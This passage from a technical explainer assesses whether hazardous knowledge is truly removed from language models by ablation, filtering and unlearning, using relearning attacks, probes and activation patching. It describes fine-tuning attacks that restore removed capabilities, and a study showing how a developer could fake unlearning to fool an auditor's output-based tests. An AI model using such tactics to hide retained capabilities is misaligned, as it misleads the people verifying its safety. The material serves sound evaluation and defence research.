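| Ordinary model after RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM, after ablation | 350 | 92 million |

RMU had changed the MLP weights in only three of the model's 16 layers, so the fine-tuning had little to repair. The ablated SGTM model took seven times as long as the RMU model to regain the capability. More importantly, it took at least as long as models whose training data had not included the biology articles.

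The measure is coarse, though. All the step counts are multiples of 25, so Shilov and colleagues may have checked the loss only every 25 steps. If so, the weak filter and SGTM differ by a single interval. The fine-tuning also used a lot of text. Its 92 million tokens equal about two thirds of the biology in the original corpus, which was 3.7% of 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million. With that much text, fine-tuning mostly teaches the model biology anew, and a small amount of leftover knowledge might save only a few steps. The early part of the curves is more informative. SGTM had a higher biology loss than the strict filter for the first 150 steps.

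SGTM was also slightly worse than the filtered models at general topics, and a weaker model may learn more slowly. In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning earlier checkpoints of the filtered models in the same way. They chose checkpoints that were about as good at general topics as the finished SGTM model, taken after 8,500 of nearly 9,700 training steps for the weak filter and 8,000 for the strict one. The SGTM model needed about as many fine-tuning steps as the weak-filter checkpoint, and its biology loss stayed higher than the strict-filter checkpoint's for roughly the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore doesn't seem to explain its slow relearning.

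A less favourable result in the same appendix is that SGTM's biology loss at first fell faster than the weak-filter checkpoint's, and then the two curves merged. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially. In terms of the formula, excess recovery was positive and the final gap was close to zero.

Another, more harmless explanation is that removing neurons damaged the network, the damage happened to be worst for biology text, and the first few training steps repaired it. A developer could tell the two explanations apart by fine-tuning the ablated model on general text until it stops improving, and then starting the relearning test. If its biology loss still fell faster than the baseline's, damage would be a less likely cause. Cloud and colleagues did such a repair in their virology experiment, but without a never-exposed baseline.

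Which explanation is right hardly matters to an attacker. If the ablated model is never better at biology than the baseline after the same amount of fine-tuning, the attacker gains nothing by starting from it. But the explanation does affect the claim that the knowledge is gone, because knowledge that was only superficially removed might come back faster under a different kind of training.

Ghosal and colleagues ran a relearning test on their NULLs model with the Harry Potter sinks off. They fine-tuned it on part of the books and measured the loss on another part. The loss curve closely followed that of the model trained on web text alone. For comparison, they took an ordinary model and applied negative preference optimisation, a post-hoc method that trains a model to give the target text a lower probability. Fine-tuning reversed the method's effect within 10 steps.

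The books share characters, places and plot, so a model trained on a few chapters gets better at predicting the others. This also helps the model trained without the books, so its curve is a suitable reference. But the test covers only the backbone and the sinks that stayed on. An attacker with the complete file would just switch the Harry Potter sinks back on.

### The adversary behind each budget

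Roland and colleagues also ran a relearning test on their models with the four realistic domains. They fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each removed domain. This is about half a million tokens per domain, or 1.3% of the domain's data available for training the 800-million-weight model. They allowed up to 200 passes through this sample and recorded the lowest loss on held-out text. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering and much better than MaxEnt. They show these results in a bar chart without printed values.

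Their budget limits the attacker's data far more than the attacker's computing power. Two hundred passes through about half a million tokens add up to 105 million tokens of processing. That is more than half of the roughly 184 million tokens, including non-biology text, that Shilov and colleagues needed to restore the SGTM model's biology capability. But a model that repeatedly reads the same few papers soon memorises them and stops improving on other papers.

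The other tests assume very different amounts of hazardous text. Cloud and colleagues retrained their Expand-Route-Ablate model on 64 forget stories, probably less than 20,000 tokens in total at a few hundred tokens each. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats.

| Test | Model size (weights) | Forget data for fine-tuning | Adversary it could stand for |
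|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues, stories | 28 million | 64 stories | Someone with a handful of documents |
| Deeb and Roger | 8 billion | 628 questions | Someone who knows part of a subject and wants the rest |
| Roland and colleagues, realistic domains | Up to 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens per domain | Someone who has collected perhaps 50 to 100 papers |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Up to 92 million tokens | A group with most of the literature in a field |
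| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Up to 300 million tokens | A well-equipped group with a large specialised corpus |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the same number of tokens has more effect on some models than on others. Half a million tokens is also a much smaller share of a large model's training data than of a small one's, which makes it harder to compare models of different sizes.

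A small amount of further training is best for finding out whether knowledge is hidden. It is enough to reconnect stored knowledge but too little to teach much, so a model that still has the knowledge recovers noticeably faster than one that never had it. Large amounts measure how much training a determined attacker would need to give the model the capability, whether the knowledge was still in the model or came from the new data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted large attacks more than ten times as well as earlier post-training defences. But Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power than they used could partly restore the capability even in a filtered model. They describe their half-million-token test as modelling a limited adversary, so a developer whose model passes it can't claim protection against a group that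 has 300 million tokens.

The attack also has to be well tuned. Too low a learning rate makes any model look resistant, and too high a rate ruins the model before it can recover the capability. Deeb and Roger showed how much this matters with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult by adding noise to a model's internal activations on harmful text. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they brought the protected model to the same accuracy as the original model with fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues set the learning rate in their realistic domains to a quarter of the highest rate used in pretraining. If that rate suited some models better than others, the models it suited poorly would look more resistant than they are.

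If ablation sets both the incoming and the outgoing weights of a neuron to zero, the neuron usually can't learn. The gradient of the outgoing weights is proportional to the neuron's activation, which is zero, and the gradient of the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weights, which are also zero. Fine-tuning would leave such neurons dead, but an attacker could revive them by first giving them small random weights. This probably makes little difference in the SGTM model, because its module is so small. With larger modules, a relearning test that leaves the neurons dead would give the ablated model less capacity to relearn than an attacker would.

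### When a model relearns more slowly than a filtered one

Slow relearning does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models that are counterexamples. Using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous domain, they removed medical documents from a corpus of educational web pages and trained models from scratch on the rest. Every 50 steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which reverses the sign of the learning signal so that the model becomes worse at predicting them.

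They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a large collection of biomedical literature, and counted how many tokens it needed to reach the loss of a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached that loss fastest. One comparison method, from *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), filters out individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. The table gives the results for models with about one billion weights. The first two columns of numbers show the change in loss before fine-tuning, relative to the unfiltered model.

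| Method | Loss on general text | Loss on answers to medical questions | PubMed tokens to reach the unfiltered model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

The DETER model needed 20 times as many tokens to recover as the filtered model, though the two had almost the same loss on general text. The model with RMU was the worst at medical questions before the fine-tuning, yet it recovered nearly as fast as the filtered model. A model's performance before fine-tuning is evidently a poor predictor of how long it takes to recover.

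If relearning time measured how much medical knowledge a model stores, the DETER model would have to store far less than a model that had never trained on the removed documents. It could store slightly less, because the filter left some medical content in the remaining web pages and gradient ascent may have erased part of what the model learned from it. But token filtering also removes medical words from those pages, and it only about doubled the relearning time, so leftover content is unlikely to account for a factor of 20. Gradient ascent more probably left the network in a state from which medicine is harder to learn, though Glarou and Jaggi don't settle the question.

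The DETER model was trained on medical documents in reverse, to make it worse at medical text while keeping it good at general text. To do this, it must contain something that distinguishes the two. It could therefore fail the baseline standard even though it is safer than the baseline against this attack. The same could be true of an ablated model that relearns more slowly than a filtered one. Slower relearning would be welcome, but it would show that the model resists fine-tuning, not that it lacks the capability.

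Another of their experiments shows even more clearly that a higher initial loss need not mean more resistance to relearning. An optimiser normally keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set the next step. Glarou and Jaggi compared models that shared these averages between ordinary training and gradient ascent with models that kept separate averages for each. In models of 113 million weights, the loss on PubMed was 10.99 higher than the unfiltered model's with shared averages and 0.47 higher with separate ones. But the relearning times were nearly the same, at 1.62 and 1.66 times that of the filtered model. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

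The absolute numbers may also be misleading. The filtered model needed only 100,000 PubMed tokens, perhaps 10 to 20 papers, to match the unfiltered one. That is too little text to teach a model medicine, so much of the early improvement probably came from getting used to the style and layout of scientific articles, which are rare among educational web pages. Glarou and Jaggi measured the unfiltered model's loss without any such fine-tuning, so the target was easy to reach. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia text for both training and testing, and their filtered models needed more than 800 times as many tokens. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by fine-tuning the original model as well.

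The DETER model reached the target loss on PubMed text well before the end of the longest attack, but when the attack ended, its loss on medical questions was still higher than the filtered model's. So a return to the ordinary loss on papers didn't mean the model had caught up on the questions. The resistance was still limited, because two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data and every model that Glarou and Jaggi attacked eventually reached the target loss.

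An ablated model may also learn virology faster than its baseline because it is better at general science, even if it never stored any virology, just as a biology graduate learns virology faster than a historian. Before attributing the difference to leakage, a developer should check that the two models learn an unrelated new subject equally fast. If the ablated model is faster only on the forget data, leakage is the most likely explanation.

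If a model relearns slowly, the same check can reveal a general difficulty in learning. If the ablated model is slow only on the forget data, it may store less of that knowledge than the baseline, or it may have become harder to train on that subject. Relearning curves can't distinguish these two cases. Glarou and Jaggi suggest examining the models' internal representations to find out whether they differ in the knowledge that remains or only in how they organise it.

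## What can probes of the internal activations show?

A relearning test measures how easily a capability comes back, but it doesn't directly show what the ablated model stored before the fine-tuning. To look for stored knowledge, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. In the network with the 1,000 invented compounds, a probe on the activation $h$ would still predict every answer correctly after the last weight was set to zero. In a language model, a fact may involve thousands of activations, and a probe's success or failure is much harder to interpret.

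### Training a linear probe

Some viruses have DNA genomes and others have RNA genomes, which is harmless textbook knowledge. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 viruses, half of each kind, and gives the model an unfinished sentence about the genome of each one. At the last word, every layer of the model produces a list of activations $\mathbf h$. A linear probe turns this list into a probability that the genome is DNA:

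$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h+b)}}$$

The tester adjusts the probe's numbers $\mathbf w$ and $b$ using 600 of the viruses, without changing the language model. The tester then measures the probe's accuracy on the other 400, where guessing would score 50%.

The tester trains a separate probe for each of the model's 24 layers. If accuracy is high in the middle layers and falls towards the output, the middle layers may encode the fact without it affecting the output. However, even if no layer encoded the fact, the best of 24 independent probes would score about 55% on 400 viruses by luck. The tester should therefore choose the layer using one set of viruses and report its probe's accuracy on another.

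Each model also needs its own probes. A probe trained on activations from before the ablation might fail on the ablated model only because the ablation has shifted the activations.

### When a probe succeeds without stored knowledge

A probe can learn the answers itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. If the same viruses appear in the training and test sentences, the probe can memorise which name goes with which answer.

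To measure this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which keep the inputs but replace the answers with random ones. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

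| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was hardly any better at the real task than the linear one, but it could memorise far more. Shrinking it to 10 hidden neurons barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell what the probe relied on. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

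Selectivity also depends on the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task was substantially lower for a model with random weights than for the trained model. An ablated model's selectivity could therefore differ from its baseline's just because its activations make words easier or harder to tell apart. A tester should report the accuracy on both the real task and the control task, as well as the difference.

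In the virus example, no test virus appears in the probe's training data, so memorising names doesn't help and a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 50%. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar control for small models that track whether a running count is odd or even. Probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences had average scores between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This control can reveal a flaw in the test, such as training items that also appear in the test set, but it cannot show where the model got its information.

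A probe may predict the right answer because the model learned it from general text, or because the probe can predict it from the virus's name. For example, a probe trained on several herpesviruses, which all have DNA genomes, could predict the genome type of another herpesvirus from its name. The tester can prevent predictions based on names by putting each virus family entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The tester also has to train the same probes on a baseline model that was never exposed to the hazardous material, to account for what the model learned from general text.

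Suppose the probe scores 74% on the ablated model, 71% on the baseline and 52% with shuffled labels. Only the 3-point difference between the ablated model and the baseline suggests leakage. The ablated model's selectivity is 22 points, but 19 of those are also present in the baseline, which never trained on the forget data. Selectivity alone would therefore overstate how much virology survived.

With 400 test viruses, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −3 to 9 points, treating the two results as independent. If the ordinary model scores 92% with its module in place, the forget data added 21 points to the baseline's score, and a leak of 9 points would be more than 40% of that gain. Testing 4,000 facts would narrow the interval to about 2 points on each side, but the result would still apply only to this pair of models.

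Other combinations would lead to different conclusions:

| Ablated model | Baseline | Shuffled labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 71% | 52% | General knowledge accounts for most of the result |
| 74% | 55% | 52% | Leakage, if the two models have the same general ability |
| 74% | 72% | 70% | The probe memorised items that also appear in the test |

Planted facts make the comparison simpler, because a probe on the baseline should score 50% on invented viruses with randomly chosen genome types.

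### When a probe fails although the information is there

Linear probes miss information that depends on a combination of activations. Suppose two activations $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the genome is DNA when the signs match and RNA when they differ. Neither activation alone gives any information about the genome. A linear probe can only separate the four combinations with a straight line, so it gets at most three of them right. A probe that could also use the product $ab$, which is +1 for DNA and −1 for RNA, would get all four right.

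Adding a hidden layer lets a probe learn such combinations, but doesn't always raise its accuracy. In one comparison in *Refit the Probe*, a non-linear probe scored 85.2% on a layer where a linear one scored 80.4%. On a layer of another model, the non-linear probe scored 52.5% and the linear one 56.0%, possibly because the non-linear probe was harder to train well. A tester should try both kinds and run the controls for each.

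A failed probe is weak evidence that the capability is gone unless the same kind of probe succeeds on the ordinary model, because the tester may have chosen the wrong layer or the wrong word in the sentence, or used too few examples. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested other measures of unlearning on models whose exposure to the target knowledge was controlled. The measure that best separated exposed from unexposed models became less reliable after further training or after the weights were compressed to lower precision. These models process images as well as text, but a developer could check a probe in the same way.

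Even a well-tested probe can only put a lower limit on the information in the activations, because a better probe might find more.

### Certificate decoders in the digit experiment

Cloud and colleagues provide the clearest example of using probes to test a gradient-routed network. They trained a network to compress each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers, called the encoding, and then rebuild the image. Gradient routing directed what the network learned from digits 0–4 into the top 16 numbers and what it learned from digits 5–9 into the bottom 16. A penalty also pushed the numbers towards zero to reduce unnecessary information in the encoding.

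They then tested each half with a "certificate" decoder, a separate three-layer network trained to rebuild all ten digits from that half alone. Its training didn't affect the encoding. If the main decoder could rebuild a digit from the full encoding but the certificate decoder couldn't, that half evidently lacked the information. Because the certificate decoders were non-linear and trained on every digit, their failure is much stronger evidence of missing information than a linear probe's failure.

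The table shows the average error per pixel for certificates on the bottom half, which was supposed to hold only 5 to 9. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

| How the encoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| All digits, with routing and penalty | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| All digits, with penalty but no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Only 5–9, with a weaker penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
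| Only 5–9, without penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With routing, the certificate produced nearly the same picture for every image of 0 to 4. In the last row, a decoder rebuilt the digits 0 to 4 from an encoder that had never processed them, so a successful certificate would not have been evidence of leakage. With a penalty, that encoder passed on much less information, though still slightly more than the routed one. The comparison is inexact because the two penalties differed in strength.

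The result also depended on the settings. With other settings, Cloud and colleagues often found a difference in average error, but the contrast between the rebuilt images was less clear. They describe separating the digits as "unnatural" for this kind of network and say it required a heavy penalty.

Such a test is harder in a language model because the model has no comparable bottleneck. The digit decoder receives only the 32 numbers, so a certificate can cover everything that passes through one half. In a transformer, a fact missing from one set of activations can still reach the output by another path, such as a later layer or attention to earlier words. Cloud and colleagues had a similar problem in an image classifier with direct connections that bypass some layers. They could separate the classes in the middle layers only after adding a layer at the start of the decoders to break the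 direct connection.

The digit test also has a complete target, since the certificate has to rebuild every pixel, whereas nobody has a complete list of what a model might know about virology. The certificate also measures how much of the input image gets through the encoding, while a probe of an ablated language model has to find facts that are only in the weights, not in the prompt.

### Generating text from the activations

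A probe can generate text instead of choosing between fixed answers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used such generative probes on models after post-hoc unlearning. They suspected that unlearning mainly changes how the model turns its last activations into words.

A matrix $W$ turns those activations into a score for every token. If a change in the activations raises all scores by the same amount, the output probabilities don't change, so a model can store a fact along that direction without revealing it. Let $S$ be the fact, $Z$ the next token in the output and $C$ the preceding text. Under some simplifying assumptions about noise, Reisizadeh and colleagues show that

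$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The left side is the information the output gives about the fact. On the right, $\mu_S$ is the average position along the direction for each value of the fact, and $\varepsilon$ measures how unequally that direction affects the scores. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output gives no information about the fact, however clearly the activations separate its values. The accompanying lower limit on the information in the activations is zero for a fact with only two possible values, but the network with the compounds shows that such a fact can also be hidden.

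For each layer, they trained a new output matrix on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material and tested it on the other 20%. The new matrix started as a copy of the model's own. They used three language models:

| Model | Forgotten material |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 400 questions about 20 invented authors |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 100 news articles and 100 questions about news |
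| Zephyr, 7 billion weights | The biology questions from WMDP, without the answer options |

The original Llama 2 model scored 56.3 for reproducing the text of the news articles. Three unlearning methods lowered this to 0.3 or less, but the probes still recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers. In one example, three unlearned models gave the wrong year for a party, while the probes on layer 28 gave the right one. Reisizadeh and colleagues report the scores for each layer only in graphs.

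On the biology questions, the generative probes recovered more from the RMU model than from models treated with two other methods, even though RMU had lowered multiple-choice accuracy the most (to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% and 42.5%). RMU had also done well in earlier tests with linear probes. The generative probes' new output matrices are linear too, so the difference may come from asking for a written answer instead of a choice between four options. The generative probes would still miss information that only a non-linear probe can find.

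The comparison doesn't include a model that never saw the material, or a control task. For Llama 2, each new output matrix has about 131 million weights but was trained on only 80 of the news questions and tested on 20. Questions about the same invented author could also appear in both the training and test sets, so the probe might have learned something about the author that helped it on the test. Fine-tuning suggests that much of the news text survived, since 75 steps brought the score for reproducing it back to around 40. But the probe results alone don't show how much of the probe's performance came from knowledge stored in the model.

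Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained models to make such probes fail, a method they call PARS. After fine-tuning, the PARS model scored 26.8 for reproducing the news articles, compared with 41.3 for the strongest earlier method they highlight. That is 35% lower, although they state 61% in the text. On the invented authors, PARS and an older method both scored 20.4 after fine-tuning. Training a model to defeat one kind of probe may move the information to where that probe can't detect it, so the developer needs a different kind of test to show that the information is gone.

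### Comparing activations before and after unlearning

An outside auditor may not know whether a company has changed the model at all. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows how easily a company could fake the usual evidence. The experiments used image classifiers, mainly ResNets (convolutional networks), and covered requests to remove either a whole class of images or selected individual images.

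To fake the removal of a class, they retrained only the last layer until the model became unsure about that class. To fake the removal of individual images, they left the model unchanged, intercepted queries about those images, and returned probabilities taken from other images of the same class. Three tests based on the model's outputs accepted 97.0% of the fake class removals and 97.7% of the fake image removals. A developer could try something similar with a language model by putting a filter for virology questions in front of it.

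Their own verifier compares the activations of the original and unlearned models. Its four measures are changes in which neurons are most active, the direction of the activation vector, which other images have similar activations, and how similar those activations are. It makes the same measurements on images the model was supposed to keep. The verifier accepts the removal only if at least two measures show a larger change on the forgotten images than chance would explain.

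It correctly classified 98.9% of the class removals and 94.9% of the image removals, and rejected over 99% of the fakes. Further tests covered other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, but no language models.

However, a change in the activations doesn't mean that the information is gone. RMU, for example, changes the activations on forget data by design, so a verifier that looks for large changes there might well accept the RMU model, yet the generative probes recovered a lot from it. The verifier did reject most models that had only been trained further on the images they were supposed to forget. But when a company had carried out only 75% of a removal, the verifier still accepted 84% of the class removals and 65% of the image removals, which would be far too lenient for a hazardous capability.

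The natural comparison for a removable module, between the model with the module on and the ablated model, could miss virology that had leaked into the remaining weights. Deleting the module will probably change the activations on virology text more than on other text, since the module was for virology, and Zhou and colleagues' verifier might accept the ablation for that reason. Comparing the ablated model with a never-exposed baseline avoids this problem, but two separately trained models can store the same fact in different activations. The tester would therefore have to compare what probes can recover from each model, not the activations themselves.

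### Probing an ablated language model

No published study appears to have trained a probe on a gradient-routed language model after ablation. Cloud et al., Shilov et al. and Roland et al. relied on measures such as loss and recovery after fine-tuning, which don't show what the remaining activations contain.

The missing experiment would take little compute compared with training the models. A developer could plant invented facts in the forget data, train an ablated model and a never-exposed baseline several times each, and probe every layer of both. GRAM also provides a way to check the probes. At an auxiliary spread of 1, every hazardous batch updates the core, so a good probe should find more of the planted facts than at a spread of 0. If it finds no difference, its failure to find the facts in the ablated model is only weak evidence that they are absent.

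Recovering a list of facts from the activations wouldn't show that the ablated model can use those facts to plan an experiment, or that it uses them when it answers. To find out whether it uses them, a tester has to change the activations and observe the output.

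## What can activation patching and restoring the module show?

In activation patching, a researcher replaces some of a model's activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. Unlike probing, this tests what the model uses to produce its output.

Suppose a model must complete one sentence about the genome of a herpesvirus, which is DNA, and another about the genome of an influenza virus, which is RNA. The researcher runs the model on the herpesvirus sentence and saves the activation (a list of numbers) at the last word after layer 12. The researcher then runs the model on the influenza sentence as far as layer 12, replaces the new activation at the last word with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model now answers "DNA", the saved activation contains the genome type in a form that the later layers use. If it still answers "RNA", even though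 a probe can read "DNA" from the saved activation, the later layers probably get the genome type from somewhere else, such as the activations at earlier words.

Researchers can also copy activations between two models processing the same sentence. If the module is removable, the obvious pair is the ablated model and the same network with the module on (the intact model). The two share all their other weights, so activations from one are usually meaningful in the other.

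### Restoring the module by degrees

The simplest causal test is to turn the module back on gradually. Roland and colleagues did this with their finished GRAM models of 800 million weights. They replaced the on/off switch of one module with a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and left the other three modules off:

$$h_{\text{out}}=\text{core}(h_{\text{in}})+t\cdot\text{aux}(h_{\text{in}})$$

As $t$ increased from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on the module's own domain rose steadily from its ablated value to about 1, while the ratio on general text stayed at about 1. All four modules behaved this way, on average over three training runs, as did the added matrices of the LoRA models.

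This makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the ablated model's poor virology performance. The rest of the network handles general text equally well at every value of $t$, and it can still use the module once it is restored. A virology score already close to 1 at $t=0$ would have been evidence against removal. If performance on general text had worsened as $t$ fell, that would have suggested that the module was also involved in processing general text.

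But a smooth return of the capability doesn't show that only the module stored it. In the network with the 1,000 invented compounds, suppose the removable module is the last weight, $w=5$. Scaling it by 0, 0.5 and 1 gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, 0.92 and 0.99. A second network might store the whole list of answers in its module and none of them in its other weights. If its module adds +5 to the output for stable compounds and −5 for unstable ones, scaling the module gives exactly the same three probabilities. Ablation removes the knowledge from the second network but only suppresses it in the first. The developer still has to compare the score at $t=0$ with a never-exposed baseline.

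### Copying activations from the intact model

A second experiment tests whether the ablated model still has the machinery that reads the module's output. The tester runs a virology question through the intact model and saves the activations of every word after layer $l$. The tester then copies them into the ablated model at the same layer and lets its remaining layers finish without the module. If $s$ is the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, the share of the lost performance that returns is

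$$R_l=\frac{s_{\text{patched},l}-s_{\text{ablated}}}{s_{\text{intact}}-s_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Copying activations is informative only at the layers in between, because the results at both ends of the network are fixed in advance. Copying before the first layer changes nothing, since the two models have the same embeddings, and copying after the last layer restores everything, since both models turn the final activations into words in the same way.

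The numbers in this table are invented, for a model with 24 layers and a module in each of them:

| What the tester copies into the ablated model | Log-probability of the right answer | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4.5 | 0% |
| Activations after layer 8 | −3.7 | 20% |
| Activations after layer 16 | −1.7 | 70% |
| Activations after layer 24 | −0.5 | 100% |
| The module's average output on virology questions, in every layer | −4.3 | 5% |

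The 70% after layer 16 shows that the last eight layers still mostly work without their part of the module if they receive the right input. The ablated model therefore fails mainly because that input lacks information, not because the later layers are broken. This result isn't evidence against removal, because the intact model computed the copied activations with the module on, so they contain the deleted knowledge.

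The last row is a stricter test of the remaining weights. An average over many virology questions can signal the topic, but it can't contain the answer to any particular question. If adding it restored 80% of the performance, the answers would have to come from the remaining weights, and the module would have acted mostly as a switch, which would be strong evidence against removal. The 5% in the example supports removal only weakly, because the remaining weights might need a different signal for each question. In the network with the compounds, for instance, the average output is zero if half the compounds are stable, so adding it would restore nothing even though $h$ still contains every answer.

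Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used patching to find out why post-hoc unlearning appears to work. They took two chat and language models with 7 billion weights, LLaMA 2 and OLMo, and made each unlearn 10 well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter. One of their two methods was gradient difference. The other, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to prefer some answers over others. They then restored different parts of the original model, five neighbouring layers at a time, and scored the result as

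$$\text{KRS}=1-\frac{E_{\text{restored}}}{E_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where $E$ is the mean squared difference from the original model's raw output scores over the next 30 tokens. A score of 1 means that the original output has returned completely.

| What Hong and colleagues restored | Knowledge recovery score |
|---|---|
| The weights that carry the neurons' output onwards | Below 0.001 |
| How strongly the neurons respond, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
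| The output of the attention heads, with everything else held fixed | At most about 0.08 (LLaMA 2) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Neuron responses and attention output together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the stored knowledge in place and changed how the model retrieves it. The first row fits this conclusion, because it shows that changes to the neurons' output weights can't explain the unlearning. The second row is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it looks, because the original model has largely computed its answer by the last layers, and copying its neuron responses may copy the answer too. Copying the same responses into a model never exposed to the knowledge would have shown how much of the 0.8 comes from copying the answer.

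The part of a model with the largest effect on the output may not be the part that stores the fact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025) compared edits to different parts of several models. Edits to the parts that look up facts resisted relearning better than edits to parts chosen mainly for their effect on the output.

### Copying from the model under test

A researcher can test what a treated model still stores by copying its activations into a model that is known to have the knowledge. If that model can still produce the right answer from them, the information may have survived. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) turns this test into a score.

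They use three models: one trained on all the data, one trained without the forget data, and one that has undergone unlearning. They first copy the never-exposed model's activations into the full model after layer $l$ and measure $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$, the drop in the average log-probability of the words in the right answer. They repeat this with the unlearned model's activations to get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. The score for one question is

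$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l\cdot\text{clip}\bigl(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l/\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l,\,0,\,1\bigr)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l}$$

where "clip" sets ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations are as useless for the answer as those of the never-exposed model, and 0 means that the knowledge is intact. The sums include only layers where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$ exceeds 0.05. At an early layer, the full model can often look up the answer itself in later layers, whatever the tester copies in. The never-exposed model's activations then cause hardly any drop, and the score leaves that layer out.

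Lee and colleagues tested the score on questions about invented authors, using models with about one billion weights. The score correctly ranked a model trained on the forget data against one trained without it 97.1% of the time. It also tracked partial exposure, which a developer looking for leakage needs it to do. A model trained without 10% of the forget data scored 0.15, and one trained without half of it scored 0.50.

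Patching can contradict a direct reading of the activations. In one example, Lee and colleagues used the phrase "historical fiction" to test a model trained to answer "I don't know". When they decoded each layer with a fixed output matrix, the knowledge seemed mostly erased, with a score of 0.80, but patching gave a score of only 0.21. The training had apparently shifted the activations so that the fixed matrix could no longer read them, but the full model's later layers could still use them.

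The score can't exceed 1, so it doesn't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one with badly damaged activations. It also covers only short factual answers, and Lee and colleagues tested it on only one benchmark.

This method would be hard to apply to a removable module. All the models in this experiment descended from the same pretrained model, so their activations were compatible. If the never-exposed baseline were trained from scratch, its activations would probably be close to noise for the intact model. $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$ would then be very large because of this mismatch rather than missing knowledge, and the ablated model would seem to have kept nearly everything. Branching both models from a shared early checkpoint might avoid this. Lee and colleagues can rank models almost as well without a never-exposed one, but they then can't measure how much of the knowledge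 is gone.

### Deleting other parts of the same size

If deleting the virology module lowers performance on virology, a developer also needs to know whether deleting any other part of the same size would have done so. GRAM has a built-in control, because the four modules in the 800-million-weight model are the same size, with 49.2 million weights each. Roland and colleagues found that virology performance was high both with all four modules on and with only the virology module on, so switching off the other three did little harm to it.

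This is an easy control to pass, because the core often trained without those modules. A harder control deletes a random 640 of the 6,400 core neurons in each layer, the same number as the module has. The result for one random set could be a fluke, so the tester should draw many. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted input, uses a similar design for attention heads, making three random draws for each number of heads in every layer.

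The developer's case is stronger if deleting the module lowers performance on virology much more than on general text, while deleting random core neurons lowers both about equally. If random deletions are just as selective, we learn little about the module from the drop in virology, since performance on virology may be more fragile than performance on general text.

The tester can also search the ablated model for leaked knowledge by deleting small groups of core neurons and looking for any whose loss harms the remaining virology performance much more than performance on general text. Such a group may hold only ordinary biology, so the tester would have to run the same search on a baseline model that was never trained on the hazardous material. The results would suggest leakage only if the ablated model had more of these groups than the baseline, or groups with larger effects.

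### A necessary module need not be the only source

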